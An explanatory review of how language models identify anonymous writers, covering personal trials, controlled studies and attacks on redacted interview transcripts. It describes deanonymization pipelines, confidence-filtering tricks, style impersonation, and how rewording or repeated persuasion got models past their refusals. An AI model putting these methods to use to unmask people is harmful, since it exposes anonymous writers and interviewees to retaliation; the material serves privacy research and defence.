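Megan McArdle, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, gave Opus 4.7 the first chapter of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, then shorter and shorter passages to find out how little it needed to identify her. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results: 1,441 words for the romance, 1,132 for a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 for the eulogy she gave for her mother.

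McArdle had removed some of the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, which made it a small test of identifier removal, but the model still identified her. It needed about a ninth as much text from the eulogy as from the science fiction, and the reason is unclear. It may be that a daughter's speech about her mother contains many personal details besides the most specific ones, and the speech is probably also closer to a columnist's usual prose than a novel is. The 124-word figure comes from the passage that worked best, so it is a poor guide to how much text the model usually needs.

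In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman describes giving Opus 4.7 three recent pieces of his writing: a paragraph about a family conversation on giving up dairy, one about a week with relatives, and an email about the fans at a dance. Opus named him each time, as did ChatGPT and Gemini. He then tried four drafts of his college application essays from 2003, between 332 and 602 words long, and none of the three models identified him from any of them.

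Kaufman concludes that his style has drifted more than Piper's. The change of subject could explain the failure just as well. One reader told him that what he writes about his family is so distinctive that rewording it might not hide his identity.

An academic who commented on Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, had the opposite experience to Piper's. Opus 4.7 could not identify them from their travel writing or opinions, even with a hint about their field, although they have published hundreds of pages of technical writing under their own name. Their writing habits may not have carried over from technical prose, or the model may never have learned them.

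Tom Chivers, a journalist at Semafor, repeated Piper's finding with a segment of his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the book was already in print and the model may have recognised the passage itself rather than Chivers's style.

### Writers the models could not name

Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and the models could not identify the writers. One friend let her use messages from a private chat channel. Opus 4.7 guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits from their subculture, so a text can point to a writer's circle even when it does not identify the writer. An attacker who can question members of that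 circle may then be able to identify the writer.

Mills, a blogger whom Claude also failed to name, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same mistakes. Mills argues that Piper is the best-known writer in her niche, so a model that recognises the niche will tend to answer with her name. The model would then identify her own texts correctly even if it could not tell her writing from that of her imitators.

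Piper's trials measured something close to recall but could not measure precision, which depends on how often the model names her as the author of other people's work. Suppose 100 anonymous texts come from her circle and she wrote two. A model that answers "Piper" for both, and for ten of the others, has perfect recall, but ten of its twelve attributions to her are wrong. In the actual trials, one such false answer came when a model was given her friend's chat messages. Nobody in these trials tested a large set of texts by similar writers to see how often such errors occur.

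Mills has blogged on Tumblr for over ten years and has published stories that drew hundreds of readers. Claude still failed to identify Mills from the full text of a recent post that accidentally included the blog's title. Mills predicts that a month of daily anonymous posts would not be enough either, but did not test this. Desai and colleagues found in a controlled test that a model's familiarity with a writer predicts its accuracy, which fits the contrast between Mills and Piper.

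A writer does not have to be famous for a model to name them. In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens (2026), who claims to be among the most minor personalities on the internet, reports that Opus 4.7 named him reliably. For the test, he wrote two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject on which he had published almost nothing. The model could not name him from the accompanying instructions alone, so the paragraphs must have supplied at least part of the evidence.

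Other users of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI, tried the same thing with mixed results:

- One supplied a whole unpublished draft, internet access and the hint that the author was a lesser-known member of the forum. The model still failed.
- The model recognised another from a long excerpt of a post but not from much shorter ones.
- A third saw their own name come first, but the model put the chance that it was wrong at more than half.
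- A fourth had never posted the story they used, which did not match their public fiction and was about 40% machine-written. Opus 4.7 named them at the first attempt.

In the most informative report, a writer tested a model on eight of their own texts, and it identified them as the author of four. Those four covered subjects that readers already associated with the writer's public profiles. The other four had the same cadence as the writer's public work but did not cover those subjects. If style alone had been enough, the model should have identified the writer from some of these too, and the writer concluded that it was mostly associating topics with people. Eight texts by one person cannot establish a general rule, but this trial was fairer than most because it reported failures as well as successes.

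### Missing failures and leaking accounts

Most of the people who published trials were already public writers, and a surprising success makes a better story than a failure. If 1,000 bloggers tried this and it worked for 30, readers might see 30 alarming posts and almost nothing from the other 970. Some people never run the test. In FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the writer was too scared to try it and assumed that it would work. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* concludes that such results "remain in the realm of anecdata".

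The successes are too specific to be luck. Even if a political essay narrowed the field to 300 likely bloggers, a blind guess would be right only once in 300 tries. The trials therefore show that a model can sometimes name the writer of a short unpublished text, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would succeed with a writer picked at random.

A model can also get information from the user's account. One of Piper's readers tried to repeat her result and kept getting the names of other bloggers, most of whom were on a list of favourite writers saved in the reader's account preferences. Claude's private mode withheld the user's name and stored memories but still passed those preferences to the model. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got "Kelsey Piper". The preferences had led the model away from the right answer in this case, but if a writer's preferences mentioned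 their own job or projects, the model could use those details to identify them. Piper had left her preferences empty, and her checks on a friend's computer and through the API also make this kind of leak an unlikely explanation for her results.

Piper's published article prints several of the passages beside her name, so if someone repeats the trial, a model with web search can now look up the answer. Another reader suspected that the request to guess an author was itself a clue. Piper regularly asks new models to do this and writes about it, so a model might have learned that she is a good guess whenever somebody asks. Her friend's messages were wrongly attributed to her, which is consistent with this suspicion but fits Mills's explanation just as well.

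### Refusals, and earlier "truesight"

Stevens repeated his trial with the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. It refused far more often than Opus 4.7 had, and it never named him when it did guess. Opus 4.7 had not been fully consistent either, and other people who tried to identify him with it had very different success rates. A better-known blogger needed four rounds of persuasion before Opus 4.8 would guess, and the 20 names it gave did not include the right one. Opus 4.7 named this blogger from the same prompt without objecting. But Opus 4.8 had earlier recognised the blogger from 500 words of a forthcoming post with the most obvious clues removed.

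Forum users disagreed about why Opus 4.8 did worse at identifying authors. Some thought that Anthropic had trained the model to avoid identifying people, but that it still could. One had noticed that when Claude seemed to fail, its answers were sometimes suspiciously close to the right person. Others pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse on unrelated tests, so the ability itself may have weakened. The second explanation would be better for writers who want to stay anonymous, because an attacker may be able to get around a refusal through prompting.

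Enthusiasts had been collecting cases like these for years under the name "truesight". Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists related reports and studies from 2023 onwards. Some early reports concerned base models, which are trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Web pages often show an author's name next to a post, so a model that learns to predict such pages also learns something about how particular people write, even if no one intends it to. Opus 4.7 was the first model to recognise Piper's unpublished writing, but one forum user reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had recognised the user's own writing a year earlier and that Opus 4.7 could not.

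### Buterin's hidden document

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tested whether he could disguise his authorship by publicly challenging people to find an Ethereum document he had written and released anonymously. In early July 2026, after 13 days, nobody had found it.

Someone eventually did, with the help of an AI model, and Buterin then explained how he had disguised the text. He had written it in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with Qwen2.5, a model he ran on his own computer, and corrected the translation's mistakes by hand. Most of the English wording therefore came from Qwen2.5, but according to Buterin, the winner's model picked up on his "intellectual habits" and the way he explains mathematics and algorithms.

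This case comes closest to showing that a person's writing habits above the level of the sentence can survive a full machine rewrite. But part of the evidence is the model's own list of clues, and Piper's experience is a reason to distrust such lists. Buterin's corrections may also have put some of his usual phrasing back into the text.

The people looking for the document had an easier task than an attacker who starts with an anonymous text and no suspect. They knew who wrote the document, that it existed, and that it concerned Ethereum. If there were 1,000 unsigned documents of that kind, finding the right one would take 10 bits, compared with 29 to single out an unknown English speaker. The 13 days without a winner do not show how much the translation helped, because Buterin did not hide a second, untranslated document for comparison.

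## Controlled tests of models naming authors from one text

Desai and colleagues measured how often models fail to identify an author by giving five models 18,677 texts of known authorship and scoring the answers. Piper and the other writers who tried models on their own work could not measure this.

### One text and nothing else

Each model received a single text and an instruction to name its author. It had no web access, no tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. It returned a name, a list of observations with quotations from the text, and a confidence level. The researchers ran nearly all the tests through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) because, in an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had passed the account holder's email address to the model. The model then quoted the address when explaining who had written one of the account holder's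 own texts.

To rule out answers from memory, the researchers needed texts that no model had seen with a name attached. The largest set was the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé, one of the paper's authors, had helped run that year's programme and had ethics approval to study the reviews. He ran every experiment on them himself so that none of his co-authors saw them. Four of the co-authors and two doctoral students contributed 398 reviews of their own.

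The other texts were public, but all appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They were 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 research papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. For the Reddit comments, the right answer was a username.

The researchers removed identifiers only lightly, deleting bylines, biographies, acknowledgements and reviewers' names but keeping most other details, including self-citations. For papers, they counted an answer as correct if it named any co-author, which makes papers easier than the other texts. For the ICML reviews, they accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Exact matching would have lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score on those reviews from 55% to 50%.

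### Which texts the models could attribute

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person, leaving out the few it did not answer.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
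| Contributed reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML result bears on Mills's suspicion that a model recognises a niche and then answers with the best-known name in it. If every reviewer wrote the same number of reviews, a model working that way could reach 55% accuracy only if the average niche contained fewer than two reviewers. Recognising a niche that small is practically the same as recognising the person. Mills's explanation may still hold for some of the wrong answers.

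Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. DeepSeek, the only model of the five that anyone can download and run privately, did poorly on every test. This matters because a company can add refusals to a model it hosts but cannot enforce them on a copy that someone else runs.

Accuracy also varied widely within each kind of text. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of the comments in Reddit's C++ forum, but only 13% in a forum for anthropology questions. Among the contributed reviews, it identified the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of meta-reviews, which summarise other people's reviews. Meta-reviews are shorter and contain less of the writer's own opinion, and only two people wrote all the meta-reviews in the set, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

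Machine-written text accounts for much of the low score on journal reviews. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as machine-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of these and for 45% of those labelled human. On reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, it reached 78%. The gap between machine and human reviews does not measure how much rewriting protects anonymity, because reviewers who have a machine write their reviews may also let it supply the opinions, and may be less prominent researchers.

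Using a language model to write also leaves evidence in the text. In a separate test on 860 documents, Fable 5.2 recognised machine prose in 81% of the texts where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the wording. It correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of those texts. When models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had written the whole text, it named the right company almost every time. An employer who knows which assistant each member of staff uses could therefore narrow down who produced such a text.

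### How much text, and how sure the model is

Fable 5.2 named the author more often when the story was longer. It did so for four of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Fame may explain some of this difference, if better-known authors published the longer stories.

Fable 5.2 is more useful to an attacker than its accuracy suggests, because its stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Across all the public texts, it was right 27% of the time, with an average confidence of 17%. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who ignored the rest would correctly attribute about 22 texts in every 100, losing five correct names but discarding about 70 wrong ones. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's confidence was of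 little use by comparison, averaging 43% when about 5% of its answers were right.

These figures depend on the mix of authors. If most had never published, a larger share of the confident answers would be wrong.

Repeating the question also helps identify which answers are likely to be right. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 about the same 1,240 Reddit comments five times. Total accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the wrong answers changed from run to run. The model gave the same username all five times for 404 comments and was right about 310 of them, or 77%. Someone who distrusts the model's stated confidence can therefore use the consistency of its answers instead.

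### Familiarity with the writer

The researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, so they tried giving a model only a person's name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They did this twice and averaged the ratings.

The ratings predicted success better than anything else tested. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 40 of the 71 stories by authors it rated 1.5 or above, and of one of the other 135. One model's ratings also predicted another's results. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 35% of the journal reviews by people Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated as known, compared with 4.5% of the rest. This suggests that the models learned about the same people from much the same material.

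More direct measures of exposure point the same way. Fable 5.2 named 2% of comments by Reddit users who had posted nothing in that forum over the previous year, and 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts. It identified all 34 stories by authors whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. Familiarity still worked better than activity. Taking one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify and one that it could not, the familiarity rating was higher for the identifiable account 89% of the time, and the number of posts was higher 78% of the time. (Even a model's familiarity is only partly about fame. Among ICML reviewers, the number of papers they had published and the number of citations they had received hardly predicted whether Fable 5.2 would identify them.)

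Writers can ask a model the same question about themselves. A low rating is some reassurance against this particular attack, though it may not hold for newer models, and it is no reassurance against an attacker who has samples of their writing.

The Reddit score overstates accuracy for the average user because active users are easier to identify and contribute more of the comments. When Desai and colleagues averaged over users instead of comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy fell from 31% to 24%.

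More reasoning helped most with writers in the middle of the familiarity scale. On a sample of 442 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named about 90% of the writers it rated very familiar at every reasoning setting. For those it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. This group had only 19 accounts, so the exact gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon showed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 also named 8% of the writers it had rated unfamiliar at the highest setting, and none of them at lower settings. A model may have learned enough to identify a writer but need more reasoning to retrieve that information.

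### Refusals and imitations

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but still refused fewer than 2% of requests. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the requests went through the API, but for 323 when they went through Claude Code.

The researchers explored this with 500 Reddit comments and two differently worded requests. Fable 5.2 correctly named 22 users in the combination that produced the most refusals and 181 in the one that produced the fewest. The model was the same each time, so its ability to recognise the writers had not changed. This shows that a model can appear far worse at identifying people than it is, though it doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 failed to name Stevens. When Fable 5.2 refused, it most often cited the harm of naming the wrong person. It cited privacy much less often, especially for Reddit comments.

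A model can also use what it has learned about a writer to impersonate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each, without any writing samples. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the comments. It attributed at least one of the two imitations to the target for 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, 9 of the 219 that it rated as familiar but had failed to identify, and none of the 149 that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified.

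No human reader judged the imitations, so we don't know whether they would fool the target's friends. But anyone who trusts a model's attributions could blame a person for a text that another model wrote to imitate them. The imitations may have matched the target's subjects as well as their style, since a model may remember an account's favourite topics.

### What gave the authors away

A model familiar with an author may have learned how they write, what they work on, or both. The ICML reviews give some reason to suspect that the models relied heavily on content. These reviews had never been public, so whatever the models had learned about the reviewers must have come largely from other writing, such as their research papers. A researcher's subject, favourite methods and disagreements carry over easily from papers to reviews. Older experiments on changes of genre found that habits of style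 carry over less well.

Citations are the plainest clue in a review's content. Reviewers often recommend their own papers, and 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the others. Part of that gap comes from machine-written reviews, which the models could rarely attribute. When the researchers excluded machine-written reviews, Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation rose from about 12% to 25%, still far below its 76% on reviews with one. Because self-citations were fairly rare, about three-quarters of Fable 5.2's correct answers on journal reviews came from reviews without one.

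Desai and colleagues also tested how well Opus 5.5 could name authors from a text's subject alone. They used 34 of the research papers and the 789 journal reviews that Pangram had not labelled as machine-written.

| What the model saw | What it had to name | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords about a paper | Two researchers who work on the problem | 12% |
| The paper's title and abstract | Two researchers who work on the problem | 53% |
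| The paper's full text | Its authors | 76% |
| Title and abstract of a paper under review | The reviewer | 2% |
| The full review | The reviewer | 28% |

The researchers conclude, correctly, that the topic alone is not enough to name a paper's authors. But the 23-point gap between the abstract and the full text does not measure the contribution of style. The full text contains far more content than the abstract, including which datasets the authors chose, whose work they discuss and their self-citations. The model's task also differed, and somebody can be an obvious answer to "who wrote this?" without being among the first two people who come to mind for a research problem. The abstract also contains some of the authors' own phrasing, so even the 53% may owe something to style. The gap amounts to only about eight of the 34 papers.

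In the comparison for reviews, working out whom an editor would ask succeeded only 2% of the time, so it cannot by itself explain the models' results. But a review also reflects the reviewer's expertise and objections, which are content rather than style. To isolate style, the researchers would need two versions of each text with the same content, one in the author's words and one in somebody else's. Their paraphrasing test, which lowered accuracy on most kinds of text, comes closer to this.

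The researchers sorted Fable 5.2's explanations for its answers on 5,000 ICML reviews into 77 topics. The model was more often right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often right when it mentioned generic features such as the layout of a review form (a correlation of −0.36). This may only be because the model describes the form when a review contains no better clues. The topics describe the explanations, not the reviews, so they cannot show that technical content caused the correct answers.

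Other explanations pointed to small details of style. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. It cited the story's theme, sentences without subjects, sentences that began with "For", and speech without quotation marks. It also correctly named Caspar Kaiser as the author of a review in *Nature Sustainability*. It cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes countries happier, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. According to the explanation, the economics narrowed the field to a few specialists, and the spelling and phrasing eliminated most of them.

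The model's account is plausible, because a clue carrying only two or three bits of information is enough to pick out one person from a handful. But like the accounts Piper distrusted, it may not describe how the model reached the name. If it does, a spelling checker set to American English could have protected the reviewer, though deleting the sentence about being a wellbeing researcher would probably have helped more.

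Desai and colleagues found an example of this in a different task, deciding whether a person or a machine had written a text. For about one in ten of the human texts, Opus 5.5's explanation included the argument that the text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. The researchers took 190 documents containing dates and changed every year to 2026. If the dates had been decisive, many answers should have changed. At most four did, no more than when the researchers ran the unaltered documents a second time.

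Checking the facts in a model's explanation doesn't show how the model identified the author. When the researchers checked 5,414 factual claims from explanations by four other models, web searches supported 96% of them. Even if a reviewer has published on the subject that the model mentions, the model may have recognised them by something else. Writing out reasons can still affect a model's answers. In the same human-or-machine task, making GPT-6.1 Sol list its observations before deciding improved its accuracy at judging where the ideas came from, by more than 10 points on some texts.

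### Attacks that start from a pool of candidates

Earlier tests of language models nearly always gave them a short list of candidate authors. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on blogs and emails with at most a few dozen candidates. Without training on these authors, the models matched or beat specially trained classifiers on some of the data, and they did better when told to attend to linguistic features. The benchmark *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) included research papers as well as blogs and emails. At the time, models could often name a famous author from the text alone but struggled with anyone less well known.

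Comparing one text with thousands of others is difficult because they do not all fit into a single request to a language model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, ran the comparison as a knockout tournament. A program that uses little computing power first discards most of the candidate texts. A language model then compares the anonymous text with small groups of the remaining candidates and picks the likeliest matches in each group to go on to the next round. The tournament is repeated several times with different random groups, so that one bad decision does not eliminate the right text for good. Each run cost about a dollar.

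They tested the system on 147,367 anonymous reviews from three years of another machine-learning conference, ICLR. The aim was to link reviews by the same person, not to name the reviewer. Since nobody outside the conference knows who wrote the reviews, nine volunteers submitted their own and reported whether the system had found any of their others. It placed at least one among its top five suggestions in 28% of cases and among its top 20 in 44%. Random choice would succeed about 0.03% and 0.13% of the time.

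The 28% success rate represents seven of only 25 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 49%. The system is clearly far better than chance, but these figures are too rough to compare with those of Desai and colleagues. Much of the success may also come from subject matter, because the program that first narrows down the candidates was designed to compare the meaning of sentences, and people tend to review papers in the same field year after year.

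Zhang and Zhang also tested larger sets of other kinds of writing. When they searched 15,000 posts by 1,500 bloggers, the top 20 included another post by the same blogger 94% of the time, or 68% without the elimination rounds. The figure for emails from the failed energy company Enron was 88%, but this is a weaker result because each of the 174 employees had 50 emails in the pool. Picking 20 emails at random would include one by the right person about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for the blogs. The instructions for emails also directed the model to greetings and sign-offs, which often contain names.

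The tournament also did better than *AIDBench*'s own method on the small tests that *AIDBench* used, with the same model. When the pool held research papers by five authors, the tournament's first choice was right 60% of the time, compared with 13% for *AIDBench*'s method.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models can identify a paper's author, which double-blind review is meant to hide from reviewers. They gave two older models a paper's title and abstract, along with five names, one of which was the paper's last author. The models had no samples of the candidates' writing. When the other four names belonged to researchers in the same field, the better model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

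Twenty graduate researchers who did the same task got 11%. Gloire and Mitra present this as a nearly fourfold advantage for the model, but the human score is oddly low. It comes from 100 judgements, and random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Something in how the participants answered or were scored may have pushed the result below chance. It is fairer to say that the model did twice as well as guessing.

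Qwen's accuracy rose to 69% when the four wrong names came from unrelated fields, so knowing who works on what accounts for a good part of its success. Gloire and Mitra attribute the rest to how researchers frame problems rather than to their writing style. However, they did not reword the abstracts, so the model could still have used the authors' phrasing. Their better argument is that the model had to name the last author, who is often a supervisor who did not write the abstract, so it could hardly have recognised that person's style.

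The model may also have favoured certain names regardless of the abstract's content. A senior researcher may look like a likelier answer than four names taken from other papers, and Gloire and Mitra ran no trial with the names alone to rule this out. They did repeat the test with each paper's least-published author as the target, and the model included the right person among its leading suspects 52% of the time. It named about two of the five candidates as suspects on average, so chance would give roughly 40%.

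Gloire and Mitra first let the models name authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse, so they switched to lists of five. Desai and colleagues did not need a list, and Fable 5.2 reached 76% when given the conference's list of 3,672 reviewers. Picking one person from 3,672 takes 11.8 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits for picking one from five. Fable 5.2 is a much newer model, however, and it worked from whole reviews instead of abstracts.

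## Attacks on text with names and details removed

Removing identifiers is the most common way to prepare interviews, medical notes and chat logs for publication. The text still shows the writer's habits and contains most of what the writer reported, which an attacker can look up with a search engine.

### Matching accounts by their contents

Lermen and colleagues needed accounts that looked anonymous but whose owners they knew. For their first dataset, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. A language model removed names, web addresses, account handles and anything else that led straight to the owner from the Hacker News accounts. It kept universities, home towns, hobbies and colleagues' names, because searching for any one of these would not find the owner. This was lighter sanitisation than even the first version of the depot complaint, which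 left out the names of the firm and the writer's colleagues. The attacker started from a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

The attack has four stages. First, a language model condenses each account's posts into a short biography. Next, another model converts each biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and the program retrieves the 100 closest to the LinkedIn profile. A cheap model then picks the most likely match, or answers that none fits, and a more capable model checks the choice. Finally, the attacker discards every match in which the checking model's confidence is too low. At 99% precision, the numerical search alone found 4.4% of the people, about a tenth as many as the full system.

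Few people link their accounts publicly, so the researchers made the other two datasets by splitting single Reddit accounts in two. For one, they took 9,781 users who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of comments as separate accounts. For the other, they split each user's comments into earlier and later sets with a one-year gap between them, and looked for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates.

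| Task | Accounts searched | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| One film forum to another | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier Reddit comments to later ones | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The paper reports up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost none for the best older method. The system reached 68% on Hacker News when the pool held only 1,000 accounts, and came close to that on the Reddit accounts split by date. Enlarging the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts protected people surprisingly little, lowering recall by 13 percentage points.

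The older method adapts a 2008 attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It relies on content too, since it compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to the rare ones. Nobody ran a stylometric program on these accounts, so the near-zero figures don't measure how well matching by style would have worked.

An attacker will often search for people who are not in the pool, so Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit accounts that had no match. They calculated that a simpler version of their system would find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. A sample of 5,000 unmatched accounts is too small to establish this. Among a million accounts with that match rate, 100 would have a match and the attacker would find nine of them, so 90% precision allows only one false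 name. If the system wrongly named someone for just one in 5,000 unmatched accounts, it would produce about 200 false names.

### How much of the match rests on facts

Lermen and colleagues call content "the primary signal" in their attack. They list writing style among the features that a model may extract, but they never tested it separately. Style can have contributed very little to the Hacker News result, because the LinkedIn data consisted mainly of jobs and schools, with hardly any prose to compare. The matching stages also worked from a model's summary of the Hacker News posts, which left out the writer's punctuation, spelling and function words.

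The Reddit accounts split by date were reduced in a similar way. A model turned hundreds of comments into a list of tags for things like the user's city, profession and hobbies, with instructions to leave out broad descriptions of tone because too many people share them. In the film test, a model first turned the comments into structured film reviews, so the matching relied mainly on which films people discussed and what they thought of them.

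The attack would have worked about as well if the Hacker News users had run every post through a tool that changed their writing style but kept the facts.

### Scientists in the Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, each of which began with a request to describe a recent research project. A language model found 24 that mentioned published work. A second model then searched the web for each publication and rated how well it matched the interview. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

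Li checked by hand the seven interviews that the model had matched to publications with very high confidence, and accepted six. In those six, the methods, results, timeline and team make-up all agreed with the publication. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team.

These matches relied on content. Few personal habits could have carried over from the informal interviews to the publications, which were formal and often had several authors. Li found many of the same technical terms in both, but these belong to the research rather than to one writer's style.

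Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so even a careful match is a judgement. Li also had no unredacted transcripts to attack, so he could not measure how much the redaction had helped or how much less useful it had made the transcripts. Lermen and colleagues later used their own agent to attack 33 of the scientists' interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right.

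The risk to the average participant was much lower than six in 24. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, attacked all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of up to four runs. That left 43 people, or 3.4%. The rate was higher for scientists than for other workers, and only three of the 125 people in creative jobs were matched. Repeating the search removes answers that come up by chance, but it would not catch a mistake the model makes every time.

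When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Anthropic clarified its description of the consent, and the transcripts were still online as of 8 January 2026.

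### Interviews with no personal style

To measure success properly, Wen and Li of Northeastern University built 822 simulated interviews about real people. They chose people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their jobs and lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then wrote an interview with each person about AI at work that included some of the facts indirectly. The researchers removed all personal names and other details that pointed directly to the subject.

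GPT-5.4-mini wrote all 822 of these interviews, with instructions never to use a dash, so an attacker could not recognise the subjects by their writing habits. The five best of 15 attackers still named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, even with search results from r/IAmA blocked. This is the clearest evidence that content alone can identify people, and removing style would not have been enough to protect these subjects.

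Without web access, three models that anyone can download also named 15% to 28% of the subjects from facts alone. When a model names an author from memory, as in the trials by Piper and the tests by Desai and colleagues, that does not by itself show that it recognised the writing.

An attacker could also use the model's confidence to filter its answers. Of the names that the six strongest attackers gave with high confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

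Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews whose subjects at least one attacker had already identified. Before any further sanitisation, 12 attackers identified the subjects of 75% of these interviews on average, and the best, Kimi K3, identified 97%. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft program that masks names, places and similar details, reduced the average to 62% and Kimi K3's score to 85%. It altered only 0.4% of the characters. The interviews contained few names by then, and attackers could usually identify people from an ordinary phrase about a role combined with a project and a period of time.

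Light paraphrasing after the masking changed only 1.5% of the characters and reduced the average to 46%, with Kimi K3 at 65%. Deleting the riskiest passages worked better, reducing the average to 35% while changing 2.6% of the characters. The researchers found these passages with a small model trained on the searches that attackers had made on other interviews. They did not measure how useful the interviews remained, and the share of characters changed is a poor substitute because deleting one short phrase could remove the most interesting fact in an interview.

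Telling the attacking model not to identify anyone reduced the average further, to 22%, but a real attacker would leave that instruction out. Even with the instruction, the person's name was already in the model's search results in 37% of the cases where the model withheld it.

### False details

Replacing true details with plausible false ones also halved the attackers' average, to 34%. Some attackers identified contradictions between the details, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named the right person.

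False details can also put other people at risk. Attackers sometimes had the right name in their search results but chose a different answer, and in 82% of those cases they named another specific person. A depot worker who changes "brake checks" to "fuel records" may lead the manager to suspect whoever handles the fuel records.

In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026) had a language model sanitise invented Reddit-style comments, then had an attacking model guess the writer's age, gender, income and relationship status. If the sanitiser replaces a man's male emoji with a female one, the attacking model becomes less accurate but may be very confident that the writer is a woman. They therefore counted a trait as private only if the attacking model's confidence fell as well as its accuracy, and found that sanitising by language models sometimes misled the attacking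 model instead. They did not test whether a model could name the author, so their results provide no evidence about how often attribution succeeds.

### What protection costs in usefulness

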